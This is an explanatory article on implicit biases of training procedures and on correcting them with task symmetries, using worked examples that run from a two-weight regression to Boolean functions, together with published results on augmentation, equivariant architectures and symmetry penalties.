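# Correcting unwanted implicit biases in learned models with symmetry-based regularisers

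## What an implicit bias is and how a symmetry can correct it

In machine learning, an implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to find some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. The term does not refer to social prejudice, though an implicit bias can produce it. Most research treats this tendency as beneficial, because it helps to explain why very large neural networks work on data outside their training set. But training can also lead to an unwanted solution, one that fits every training example but behaves wrongly on inputs where the examples do not determine the model's output.

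One way to correct an unwanted implicit bias is to use a known symmetry of the task. For example, the order of two inputs may be irrelevant to the correct answer, but the model gives different answers for the two orders. A developer can build the missing symmetry into the model's architecture, its data, its loss (the number that measures how far its outputs are from the targets) or the way its weights enter the calculation. If the developer adds a loss term or extra data to do this, the addition is a regulariser, because it changes which solution training tends to reach.

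### Why the data leave the choice open

A neural network computes its output from its input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Gradient descent, the standard way to train one, starts from initial weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, points out that networks used in practice often have far more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the examples, and most of them do badly on new data. Gradient-based training nonetheless tends to end at settings that do well, even without a regulariser.

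The loss cannot explain which perfect fit training selects, since it has the same value at all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) attributes the selection to the algorithm, the starting point, the parametrisation (how the weights enter the function) and the path that training follows. Whether the selected fit is good depends on the data and the architecture.

An implicit bias does not always lead to a good model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes training pipelines that can return many models with equally strong scores on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that the developers kept back for testing. Those models can behave very differently in deployment, and the paper gives examples from computer vision, clinical risk prediction and medical genomics. Held-out scores therefore do not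 separate the wanted model from the unwanted one. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) explains why this happens: training minimises error on one distribution of inputs, which by definition does not determine performance on a different one. Vardi describes a case where the bias itself looks harmful, because gradient methods tend to reach networks that a tiny change to the input can fool, even where more robust networks exist.

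### One training point and two weights

The smallest example of this has two weights. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single point, with input (2, 1) and target 3. The loss is ½(2w₁ + w₂ − 3)², which is zero for every pair of weights on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 3. The pairs (1.5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3) all lie on this line, but for the new input (1, 2) they give predictions of 1.5, 3 and 6.

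Gradient descent from (0, 0) converges to a different solution from these three. The gradient of the loss is the current error multiplied by the input (2, 1), so every step moves the weights along the direction (2, 1). With a step size of 0.1, the weights go to (0.6, 0.3), then to (0.9, 0.45), and the remaining error halves each time. They converge to (1.2, 0.6), where the line from (0, 0) along (2, 1) meets the line of perfect fits. On (1, 2), this model predicts 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4.

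That point is also the perfect fit with the smallest weights, measured by w₁² + w₂². Any other perfect fit differs from (1.2, 0.6) by some multiple t of (1, −2), the only direction that leaves the training prediction unchanged. Since (1, −2) is perpendicular to (2, 1), Pythagoras gives the other fit a squared length of 1.8 + 5t², which is larger than 1.8 unless t is zero. Zhao uses the same perpendicularity argument to prove the result for any solvable system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. The proof assumes infinitely small steps. *Iterative regularization for low complexity regularizers* (2022) gives the condition under which the result still holds for steps of ordinary size, which here means a step size below 0.4.

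The solution is small partly because training starts at zero. Vardi explains that from any other starting point, training with very small steps converges to the perfect fit closest to that point. Changing the algorithm can also change the solution. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) mentions that coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, might reach a different solution on such problems. It does so in the two-weight model, where the result even depends on which weight is adjusted first. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) makes the general point that changing the optimisation algorithm, or even just its settings, can change the bias.

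The implicit bias also depends on the parametrisation. Suppose each weight is the square of an underlying number, and gradient descent adjusts those numbers, starting very close to zero. Zhao shows that training then favours the non-negative fit with the smallest sum of weights, which tends to put some weights at exactly zero.

| How training proceeds | Weights reached | Prediction on (2, 1) | Prediction on (1, 2) |
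|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | (1.2, 0.6) | 3 | 2.4 |
| Coordinate descent, w₁ first | (1.5, 0) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Coordinate descent, w₂ first | (0, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| Gradient descent on square roots of the weights, tiny start | (1.5, 0) | 3 | 1.5 |

All four procedures fit the single training point perfectly, so any reason to prefer one of the last-column answers has to come from outside the data.

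### Symmetries of the task

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the amounts that two people pay into a shared account, and the target is the balance. The balance does not depend on who paid which amount, so the right answer is 3 for both (1, 2) and (2, 1), and all four rows of the table are wrong.

Swapping the two inputs is a task symmetry here, meaning a transformation of the inputs under which the correct output stays the same or changes in a known way. If the output stays the same, the function is invariant. The label "cat" should not change when the cat moves left in the photograph. *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) gives the example of a molecule's ionisation energy, which is the same however the molecule is rotated. If the output transforms in a matching way, the function is equivariant. An outline drawn around the cat should move left with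 the cat, and a molecule's magnetic moment, which has a direction, should rotate with the molecule. For a function f and a transformation g, invariance means f(g·x) = f(x) and equivariance means f(g·x) = g·f(x).

The symmetries of a task usually form what mathematicians call a group. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025), in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, introduce the idea with the rotations of a square by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Doing any two of these rotations in a row gives a rotation in the set, the rotation by 0 degrees changes nothing, and each rotation has one that undoes it. A group is any set of transformations with these three properties, as long as combining three in a row also gives the same result whichever neighbouring pair is combined first.

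The orbit of an input is the set of all inputs you can get by applying members of the group to it. A picture of the Mona Lisa has an orbit of four pictures under the four rotations, and an invariant face recogniser gives the same output on each of them. The swap gives a group with two members, swapping and doing nothing. Under this group, the orbit of (2, 1) contains (2, 1) and (1, 2), while the orbit of (1, 1) contains only (1, 1).

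A symmetry can supply information that the training data lack. An invariant function has the same value at every input in an orbit, so one labelled example determines the function on its whole orbit. The training set above has one point, but together with the swap it determines the function at two inputs.

### Symmetries of the parameters

The word "symmetry" has a second meaning in this field, which leads to a different remedy. A parameter symmetry is a transformation of a model's weights that leaves its predictions unchanged or, in a looser sense, leaves its loss unchanged even if the predictions change. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many of these transformations. For example, exchanging two neurons in the same layer, together with all their connections, does not change the function the network computes. In a network with the common ReLU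 activation, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, doubling the weights coming into a neuron and halving the weights going out also leaves the function unchanged.

Exchanging w₁ and w₂ in the two-weight model is not a parameter symmetry. It turns (1.2, 0.6) into (0.6, 1.2), which predicts 2.4 on the training input, so both the prediction and the loss change. But if w₁ is written as a product u·v, doubling u while halving v is a parameter symmetry, because it leaves w₁ unchanged.

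A parameter symmetry like this comes from the model's design and holds for every task, so it carries no information about which answers are right. It does, however, affect which answers training reaches. Zhao and colleagues note that weight settings in the same orbit have the same loss but can have different gradients, so training can proceed differently from each. Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, study a noisy form of training and derive its preference for certain functions from the parameter symmetries alone. In linear networks, for instance, the preference is for low-rank functions, roughly those that depend on only a few combinations of the inputs.

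A developer can use a task symmetry by restricting or penalising functions that break it, and a parameter symmetry by redesigning the parametrisation so that training favours the wanted functions without any penalty. *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) does the latter for a model whose weights should be −1 or +1. In its experiments, the resulting preference matched the one induced by an explicit penalty.

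### Breaking the tie

For the shared account the task symmetry is the useful one. If a model of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ receives an input and then its swapped copy, its two predictions differ by (w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂). On the training input (2, 1) the second factor is 1, so the squared violation of the symmetry is simply (w₁ − w₂)². Add it to the loss with some positive strength λ:

½(2w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + λ(w₁ − w₂)²

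Neither term can be negative, so the total is zero only where both terms are. The first is zero on the line of perfect fits, and the second is zero where the weights are equal. These two lines cross only at (1, 1), which is therefore the only minimiser for every positive λ. The penalty thus selects one of the perfect fits without making the fit worse. The resulting model predicts 3 on both (2, 1) and (1, 2).

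The starting point no longer affects the final answer either. Without the penalty, the loss surface has a flat valley along the line of fits, and training stops wherever it enters the valley. The penalty tilts the valley floor towards (1, 1). The size of λ still affects how long training takes to get there. With a very small λ, gradient descent from zero first arrives near (1.2, 0.6) and then moves slowly along the valley, at a rate roughly proportional to λ, so stopping early would leave the old bias almost intact.

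Ordinary regularisation towards small weights adds (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) instead. This puts the minimum at (2, 1) times 3/(5 + λ), which misses the training target for every positive λ. As λ shrinks to zero, the minimum approaches (1.2, 0.6), the same solution that gradient descent reaches without a penalty. Zhao proves this limit for linear systems in general. The swap penalty is zero at one of the perfect fits, so it can single out that fit without pulling the model away from the data, and the selection is based on a fact about the task rather than the size of the weights.

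### What the symmetry has to do

Generalising from the example, correcting an unwanted bias requires a transformation for which the wanted solution obeys the symmetry and the unwanted one violates it. We can then penalise violations or make them impossible.

The penalty has no effect if the unwanted solution also satisfies the symmetry. For example, reversing the sign of both inputs to an account balance should reverse the sign of the balance. Every model of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has this property, including the one with weights (1.2, 0.6), so the penalty is zero for all weights and gradient descent reaches the same solution as before.

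If the wanted solution violates the symmetry, the penalty makes the result worse. Suppose the true rule were 1.5 times x₁, which also gives 3 on the training input. The correct output on (1, 2) would then be 1.5. Plain gradient descent predicts 2.4, and the swap penalty raises the prediction to 3, further from the truth. The training loss is zero in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell whether the symmetry holds. That evidence has to come from knowledge of the task or from examples that test the symmetry.

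Correcting the two-weight model's bias without worsening its fit also requires a function that both fits the data and has the symmetry. If we add a second training point, input (1, 2) with target 0, no such function exists. Reducing the penalty then worsens the fit, and λ controls the trade-off.

Even a correct symmetry may leave many possible interpolants (functions that pass through the training data), though it reduces them to those that, in the words of *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), "satisfy the symmetry priors". For example, if the model has a third input that plays no part in the swap, the single training point and the penalty together still allow a whole line of solutions. Gradient descent from zero again picks the smallest of them, so the implicit bias still determines which of the remaining solutions the model learns.

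In the two-weight model, we can work out in advance which solution training will reach, and so which one a symmetry must exclude. This is already hard for a single ReLU neuron trained on squared error. Vardi reports that there is no non-trivial function of the neuron's weights that gradient descent, starting from zero and taking very small steps, is guaranteed to minimise, although the weights it reaches have at most twice the norm of the smallest weights that fit the data perfectly. For larger nonlinear networks with this kind of loss, Vardi describes the understanding of implicit bias as very limited. More is known about classification, including a preference for a maximum margin, but a developer working with a real network will often have to find the bias by experiment before choosing a symmetry to counter it.

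## Finding what training prefers and which symmetry rules it out

A developer can find the implicit bias of a training procedure either by deriving it mathematically, as with the two-weight model, or by training a model and looking at its outputs on inputs for which the training data doesn't determine the output. The aim is to know the unwanted solution well enough to find a symmetry that it violates.

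### Deriving the bias

For linear regression, gradient descent from zero reaches the fit with the smallest weights. Classification needs a different analysis, because its usual loss, the logistic loss, has no minimum when some weights classify every training example correctly. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and assigns the label +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. The loss keeps shrinking as the result moves further from zero on the correct side, so doubling weights that classify every example correctly always lowers it. Training therefore makes the weights grow without limit, and only their direction can converge.

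*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that this direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier from any starting point, if the step size is small enough. The margin is the distance from the boundary between the two labels to the nearest training example. Late in training, an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its distance from the boundary, so the nearest examples determine the direction. With a single training example, (2, 1) labelled +1, the weights end up pointing along (2, 1). This classifier labels (3, −2) positive and (−2, 3) negative, so it violates the swap symmetry, as the regression model did.

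Convergence to the maximum margin is very slow. After t steps, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t and the gap to the maximum margin to 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the gap. A developer who stops when the loss looks negligible may therefore have a classifier some way from the one the theorem predicts.

A different preference appears when every input is +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a sum of products of distinct inputs, each with a coefficient. For example, the majority vote of three voters is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃). The degree of a function is the number of inputs in its longest product, which is 3 here. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies training sets that never contain certain combinations of inputs. It proves that, for several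 simple models, gradient descent approaches the minimum-degree interpolator. Among functions that fit the data, this one has the smallest squared coefficients on the highest-degree products, with ties settled by the next degree down, and so on.

Suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. The minimum-degree fit to the majority is then ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃), which has degree 2. It is right on every training input, but when voters 1 and 2 vote −1 and voter 3 votes +1, it gives +1 instead of −1. It also treats voter 3 differently from the other two, which a majority vote never does.

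In one of the proofs, this bias comes from a preference for small weights. A random features model has fixed random weights in its first layer, and training adjusts only the output weights. The random features contain only a small component of any product of many inputs, so the model needs large output weights to represent such products. For a solution of degree k on d inputs, the squared length of the output weight vector must grow at least as fast as dᵏ. Gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest output weights, which contains high-degree products only where necessary.

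Abbe and colleagues found the same preference in experiments with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One target was a sum of fifteen products, each multiplying three neighbouring inputs on a circle, so moving every input one place round the circle left the sum unchanged. Training omitted all inputs whose first three values were −1. Both the transformer and the random features model replaced the product of those three inputs with lower-degree terms, which broke the symmetry. Neither model extended the pattern to this product, although the other fourteen were still available as examples.

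### Limits of derivation

Minimum norm and minimum degree both describe training as if it minimised some extra quantity among the perfect fits. It would be convenient if every training algorithm had such a quantity. Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, show that this is not so for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a randomly drawn example. They look at convex problems, where the loss has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. An admissible regulariser, in their definition, is a non-negative function of the weights that

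- has a minimum of zero,
- is not constant once the starting point is left out, and
- does not drop abruptly right next to a point that it penalises.

For every such regulariser, they construct a convex problem where some other weights have a strictly lower penalty than the ones SGD finds and a training loss at least as low.

Their basic example has two weights that start at (0, 0). The perfect fits are the points (a, 1) with a ≥ 0. The loss is half the smallest value of p² + pq + q² over all perfect fits, where p and q are the gaps between the current weights and that fit. The cross term pq makes the first step go in the direction (1, 2). Later the gradient becomes vertical, so the first weight stops changing. With very small steps, training ends at about (0.19, 1) rather than at (0, 1), the perfect fit nearest the start.

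If the loss used the ordinary squared distance p² + q², training would end at (0, 1). Both end points are perfect fits in both problems, so a regulariser that explained both outcomes would have to penalise them equally. No strongly convex function (roughly, one that curves upwards in every direction), such as the squared length of the weights, can explain both outcomes. If such a function has the same value at two points, it is lower somewhere between them. Every point between these two end points is also a perfect fit, so the function would favour one of those instead.

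Choosing a different regulariser for each data distribution does not always work either. Dauber and colleagues construct a distribution where it fails, in problems with about as many weights as examples, or more. Whatever the regulariser, it can leave so many equally good candidates that an arbitrary choice among them has no guarantee on new data. These problems are artificial, and minimum norm still correctly describes the bias for linear least squares. But a developer who knows the bias for one loss needs a new argument before assuming it for another.

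What training prefers also depends on the optimiser and the coordinates. The optimiser Adam rescales the step for each weight separately. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained a two-layer ReLU network to separate two classes of points in the plane, where the best possible boundary is curved. Adam learned a curved boundary close to the best one, while gradient descent learned a straight line. They then rotated the data by less than six degrees. Gradient descent's line rotated with the data and was as good as before, but Adam now learned a straight line that was worse than gradient descent's.

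The proof is for SignGD, a simplified version of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. If the classes are distinct enough for the given rotation, the two gradient components of each hidden neuron have the same sign at every step. Each neuron's weights then move along a diagonal, and the boundary converges to the line x₁ = −x₂ regardless of the rotation angle. Adam also reached this line in the experiments. Gradient descent has no preferred axes, so rotating the data and the starting weights together rotates every later step.

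DePavia and colleagues restored Adam's curved boundary by training in a different coordinate system for the weights, which they computed from gradients at randomly sampled weight settings. They also needed an unusually large value of the constant that damps Adam's rescaling.

The minimum-degree bias depends on how the inputs are encoded. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, give an example where the target is the constant 1 and the first input is always 1 in training. If each of the other inputs takes at least three values instead of two, a certain random features model learns a function close to 0.4x₁ + 0.6. This function fits the training data perfectly, but so does the constant 1, which has a lower degree.

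### Measuring the bias

When no theorem covers the model, a developer can train it as usual and evaluate it on inputs for which the training data doesn't determine the output. Transformed copies of existing examples are often the easiest such inputs to make.

In small Boolean problems, a model can be tested on every input. Fifteen variables have 32,768 combinations of values, and the coefficient of any product of variables is the average, over all combinations, of the model's output times that product. Abbe and colleagues used this method to find which of the many possible fits a network had learned.

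The researchers also found exceptions to the minimum-degree rule. In one set of experiments, the target was the product of two of sixteen inputs, and one of the two was always +1 in training. Transformers in which every position can draw on every other position learned to ignore the fixed input, as the rule predicts. The researchers then tried causal attention, where each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, and removed the learned position markers. When the target was x₀x₁ and x₁ was fixed, this variant learned approximately x₀. When x₀ was fixed instead, it learned 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁ on average. Under the rule, it should not matter which of the two inputs is fixed, so a developer relying on theory alone would have missed this difference.

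With real data a developer cannot test every input, but a transformed test set can still reveal much about what training prefers. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that are nearly all upright. It classified 98.8% of the ordinary test images correctly, but only 40.7% after random rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. On ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional object models, random rotation reduced accuracy from 78.1% to 16.9%. A network that averages over the four rotations, and so gives the same answer for all of them, scored 98.0% on the digits, which shows that they remain readable when rotated and that ordinary training had produced a classifier that depends on orientation.

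Theory can still suggest what to measure in a network too complicated for a proof. *Position* (2026) notes that later work extended the maximum-margin result to homogeneous deep networks, where multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. The paper proposes tracking the margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, after the training error reaches zero. Lyu and Li did this in 2020 for image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR and found that the margin kept growing.

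### Choosing a symmetry

Suppose the target is x₁x₂, where both inputs are +1 or −1, but x₂ is always +1 in the training data. The training data then contains only two cases, (1, 1) with target 1 and (−1, 1) with target −1. The lowest-degree fit is x₁, which is wrong on both of the remaining cases, where x₂ is −1. The sixteen-input experiments had the same kind of problem, with fourteen additional inputs that were irrelevant.

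Every function of two such inputs has the form a + bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₁x₂, so we can write the model this way to see what a symmetry would add. The two training examples require a + c = 0 and b + d = 1, which leaves two of the four coefficients free.

The product does not depend on the order of its inputs, so swapping them is a task symmetry. The fit x₁ violates it, since it gives −1 on (−1, 1) and 1 on (1, −1). Invariance under the swap requires b = c, which leaves the family

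−b + bx₁ + bx₂ + (1 − b)x₁x₂

with b free. Every member gives the correct answer of −1 on (1, −1), because that input is the swapped copy of a training example. On (−1, −1), however, the output is 1 − 4b, which can be any number. The correct function has b = 0. The lowest-degree member has b = 1 and is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives −3.

| Input | In the training data? | Correct output x₁x₂ | x₁ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
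|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | yes | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | no | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | no | 1 | −1 | −3 |

Training will probably end at x₁ + x₂ − 1 here. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer and a random features model on a target that was again the product of two inputs. Their training data contained every combination of those two inputs except (−1, −1), the same three cases that the swap makes available. Both models learned functions very close to x₁ + x₂ − 1. Enforcing the swap would therefore replace one wrong solution with another that has no swap penalty.

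The product also stays the same if both inputs change sign, so we can require f(−x) = f(x) too. Reversing both signs changes the sign of bx₁ and cx₂ but does not change the other two terms. The requirement therefore forces b = c = 0, and the training examples give a = 0 and d = 1, so f(x) = x₁x₂.

The orbits explain the difference. Under the swap, (−1, 1) and (1, −1) form one orbit, while (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each form a separate orbit. The orbit of (−1, −1) contains no training example, so invariance under the swap gives no information about the correct output there. Reversing both signs pairs (1, 1) with (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) with (1, −1). Each pair contains a training example, so the sign reversal would have been enough without the swap. In general, a symmetry determines the output only on inputs whose orbit contains a training example, and the output on all other inputs still depends on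 the implicit bias.

A developer can check this before training. Suppose the task is to compute the majority of fifteen votes, but the training data contain only cases with at most seven votes of −1. The correct answer on the training data is then always +1, and the lowest-degree fit is the constant 1. Reordering the votes does not change the majority, but it also does not change how many votes are −1, so invariance under reordering adds no information about cases with eight or more. Reversing every vote must reverse the result. This equivariance maps each case with at most seven votes of −1 to one with at least eight, so together with the training data it determines the answer on every input.

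These symmetries were easy to justify because the target was known. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022), which raised the question of how to reverse the low-degree bias, noted that a developer would have to justify favouring particular symmetries. The two training examples in the product task cannot provide that justification. They lie in different orbits under both the swap and the sign reversal, so their labels can neither confirm nor contradict either symmetry.

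### Testing the data for a symmetry

Data can fail to respect a symmetry in two ways. The correct outputs may not transform as the symmetry requires, or transformed copies of the inputs may not be as common in the dataset as the originals. Photographs of coffee mugs are an example of the second, because an upside-down mug is still a mug but few photographs show one. Lawrence and colleagues call this distributional symmetry breaking and provide a test for it. The test uses no labels and assumes that the task symmetry is correct, so a developer has to establish that separately.

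The procedure is simple:

1. Divide the inputs at random into two halves.
2. Apply a random member of the group to each input in one half, and leave the other half unchanged.
3. Train a small classifier to tell the two halves apart.
4. Measure its accuracy on new inputs that went through the same procedure.

If every member of an orbit is equally common, no classifier can do better than 50%. If the dataset contains only one orientation of each object, the best possible accuracy for a group of r transformations is 1 − 1/(2r). It falls short of 100% because the random transformation is sometimes the one that changes nothing. For the four rotations of MNIST digits, the limit is 87.5%, and the measured accuracy was 86.9%. In the product task, if both training examples are equally common, the best possible accuracy is 75% for the sign reversal, the maximum for a group of two, and 62.5% for the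 swap, because swapping (1, 1) has no effect.

Lawrence and colleagues found strong symmetry breaking in several widely used scientific datasets. On QM9, which contains about 133,000 small molecules, the classifier identified rotated molecules with 98.3% accuracy, probably because the software that generated the molecular structures aligns them by default. They also tested a dataset of crystals written as text for a language model. The order of the atoms in the list should not matter, but the classifier distinguished shuffled lists from the originals with 95% accuracy. This may explain an earlier observation that shuffling the atoms during training made the language model worse at generating crystals.

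A high score means that the data leave the model's behaviour on transformed inputs largely open. It does not tell us whether enforcing the symmetry will improve accuracy on the original test set. Lawrence and colleagues compared ordinary training with augmentation (training on randomly transformed copies), testing both on unrotated data:

| Dataset | Test for symmetry breaking | Result without augmentation | Result with augmentation |
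|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 86.9% | 98.8% correct | 97.6% correct |
| ModelNet40 objects | 93.9% | 78.1% correct | 62.0% correct |
| QM7b molecules, dipole moment | 89.7% | error of 0.100 atomic units | error of 0.052 atomic units |

Augmentation lowered accuracy by sixteen percentage points on ModelNet40 but nearly halved the error on QM7b, although both datasets have strongly preferred orientations. One possible reason is that orientation helps to predict the label in some datasets and not in others. To test this, the researchers predicted the labels from orientation alone, then repeated the test after rotating the inputs at random. For ModelNet40, accuracy was 12.5% with the original orientations and 8.9% with random ones. For the molecular properties they tested with molecules in their original orientations, the difference was at most about 5%. They do not yet know how predictive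 orientation must be before a developer should expect augmentation to hurt.

This does not explain why symmetry helps so much with molecules that are already aligned. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that it may help with small groups of atoms, which recur in many orientations even when whole molecules do not. When they ran the test on local neighbourhoods from QM9 instead of whole molecules, the classifier's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 65.9%. The drop is consistent with their explanation but does not establish it.

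Augmentation obviously removes information about orientation, because it randomises it. Lawrence and colleagues prove that an equivariant network loses the same information even if it trains only on the original data. Let f be the network, x an input with target y, and g any member of the group. Assume that the loss ℓ does not change when the same transformation acts on both the output and the target. Then

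ℓ(f(g·x), g·y) = ℓ(g·f(x), g·y) = ℓ(f(x), y).

The first step uses the equivariance of the network and the second uses the assumption about the loss. Transforming an example therefore leaves its loss unchanged for every setting of the weights, so the gradient is unchanged too. Two training runs that start from the same weights will take the same steps, even if each example in one run is rotated by a different amount. The argument also applies to Adam, which computes its steps from the gradients. Training an equivariant network on upright chairs therefore produces the same network as training it on the same chairs in random orientations.

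Whether that loss matters depends on where the model will be used. An equivariant network scored 60.1% on ModelNet40, and by design it would do equally well on rotated objects. The ordinary network scored 78.1% on upright objects but 16.9% on rotated ones. It is the better choice if objects will always be upright, since their orientation is then legitimate evidence, but not if they can arrive in any orientation.

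## Imposing a symmetry of the task by architecture, augmentation or penalty

Developers can impose a chosen task symmetry by building it into the architecture, augmenting the training data or adding a penalty to the loss. For squared loss, a short calculation shows that these methods are closely related and that augmentation already includes a symmetry penalty.

### The three methods

Hard-wiring a symmetry means choosing an architecture that can represent only functions with that symmetry. A linear model with two interchangeable inputs, for example, uses the same weight for both. In larger networks, developers usually make every hidden layer equivariant and the last layer invariant.

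Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, work with cyclic groups, in which every member is a repetition of one transformation. The developer only has to check that one transformation. For example, the four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees form a cyclic group, so if a quarter turn of the input never changes the output of a linear map, no other rotation in the group does either.

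Rotations by arbitrary angles form a continuous group, which has no smallest turn to check. Otto, Zolman and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning*, use rates of change instead. For rotations of the plane, a smooth function f is invariant if

−x₂ ∂f/∂x₁ + x₁ ∂f/∂x₂ = 0

at every point, which means that the output has zero rate of change as the input begins to rotate. A few such equations are enough for any connected group with smooth parameters.

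Augmentation adds transformed copies of the training examples, with labels transformed to match, and leaves the architecture unchanged. Full augmentation uses every transformation in the group. If the group is large or continuous, the developer has to use a sample instead.

A symmetry penalty measures the violation directly. For invariance it is

P(f) = E‖f(gx) − f(x)‖²,

where E is the average over inputs x and group members g. For equivariance, g·f(x) replaces f(x). The developer adds λP(f) to the loss, with λ setting the strength. The formula contains no labels, so unlabelled inputs can be used to compute it.

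Averaging over a continuous group can take a lot of computation, so Otto and colleagues penalise the rates of change instead. Their penalty also allows the model to break part of a symmetry to fit the data. Suppose the candidate symmetries are all the rotations in space, but the data come from objects falling under gravity. The model should then keep only rotations about the vertical axis. The penalty encourages this by approximating the number of independent symmetries the model breaks.

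### How augmentation contains a penalty

Take a finite group, a model f with a single numerical output, and a task whose correct output is invariant. Let Qf be the average of f over the group:

(Qf)(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gx),

where |G| is the number of transformations and the sum runs over all of them. Qf is always invariant. Assume also that the input distribution is invariant, so that x and gx are equally likely. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, prove that Qf is then the closest invariant function to f, where squared distance is the average squared difference in output.

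Let r = f − Qf be the part of f that violates the symmetry. Averaging r over the group gives zero. Since Qf has the same value at x and gx, the difference f(gx) − f(x) equals r(gx) − r(x). Squaring this and taking the average gives

P(f) = E[r(gx)²] + E[r(x)²] − 2E[r(gx)r(x)].

The first two terms are equal because x and gx have the same distribution. The last term is zero, because for each x the average of r(gx) over the group is zero. Writing ‖r‖² for the average of r(x)², we get

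P(f) = 2‖f − Qf‖².

Now consider augmentation. For an example with input x and label y, the model's predictions on the transformed copies have mean Qf(x). The average squared distance of several numbers from y is the squared distance of their mean from y plus their variance. Averaging over the examples gives

E[(f(gx) − y)²] = E[(Qf(x) − y)²] + ‖f − Qf‖².

The augmented loss is therefore the loss of Qf plus half the symmetry penalty P(f). Augmentation fixes the strength of this penalty, but adding λP(f) to the augmented loss increases the coefficient of ‖f − Qf‖² from 1 to 1 + 2λ. Hard-wiring the symmetry makes f equal to Qf, so that term is zero.

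We can check this with the weights (1.2, 0.6) that gradient descent reached in the two-weight model. They predict 3 on (2, 1) and 2.4 on its swapped copy, and the target is 3 for both. The augmented loss is (0 + 0.36)/2 = 0.18. The mean prediction, 2.7, has a squared error of 0.09, and the variance of the two predictions is also 0.09.

Real training sets are rarely invariant, but the augmentation formula still holds if ‖f − Qf‖² is averaged over the augmented inputs, which form an invariant set. If the joint distribution of the original inputs and labels were already invariant, augmentation would leave the expected loss unchanged, but it would still help because finite datasets have gaps.

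The same calculation works for equivariance if Qf is the average of g⁻¹·f(gx) and the transformations preserve the lengths of outputs, as rotations do. It depends on squared loss. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is convex in the model's raw outputs, so averaging those outputs over the group still never increases the augmented loss, but the reduction is no longer a simple squared distance.

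### When the methods have the same solution

The formula for the augmented loss also shows when augmentation and hard-wiring have the same best solution. If an architecture can represent Qf whenever it can represent f, then any function with the lowest augmented loss must be symmetric on the augmented training inputs, because replacing f with Qf removes the penalty term and leaves the other term unchanged.

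Linear models satisfy this condition, because averaging a linear function over transformed inputs gives another linear function when the transformations are themselves linear. They still satisfy it if we penalise large weights. Lawrence and colleagues, in their work on symmetry breaking in datasets, also prove that full augmentation and invariant features give exactly the same result in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on squared weights. After augmentation, the labels are uncorrelated with the non-invariant part of the input, so the weights on that part are zero.

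Nonlinear networks usually don't meet the condition, because the average of four copies of a network is generally a larger network, which the original architecture may not be able to represent. Even a perfect fit to the augmented data makes the model symmetric only on the orbits of the training inputs, and a flexible network can still violate the symmetry elsewhere.

Duan and Montúfar investigate whether training reaches the best solution in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear activations. One layer is narrower than both the input and the output, which restricts the rank of the functions the network can represent. The set of allowed functions is then curved, so the problem is no longer ordinary linear regression. Their results assume squared loss, a finite cyclic group and, for augmentation, transformations that preserve the lengths of inputs.

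In one comparison of the three methods, hard-wiring and full augmentation have the same critical points (where the gradient is zero) in the space of functions. One is the global minimum and the rest are saddles, from which the loss falls in at least one direction, so there are no other local minima in which training could get trapped.

A penalty generally adds more saddles than hard-wiring or augmentation. For example, a network might have six inputs, two hidden neurons and six outputs, with a symmetry that swaps the inputs within three pairs simultaneously. An invariant linear function can then depend only on the three pair sums. For this case, the formulas in the paper give 3 critical points for hard-wiring and augmentation, but 15 for the penalty. All except the global minimum are saddles, so the additional ones may slow training but do not create bad local minima.

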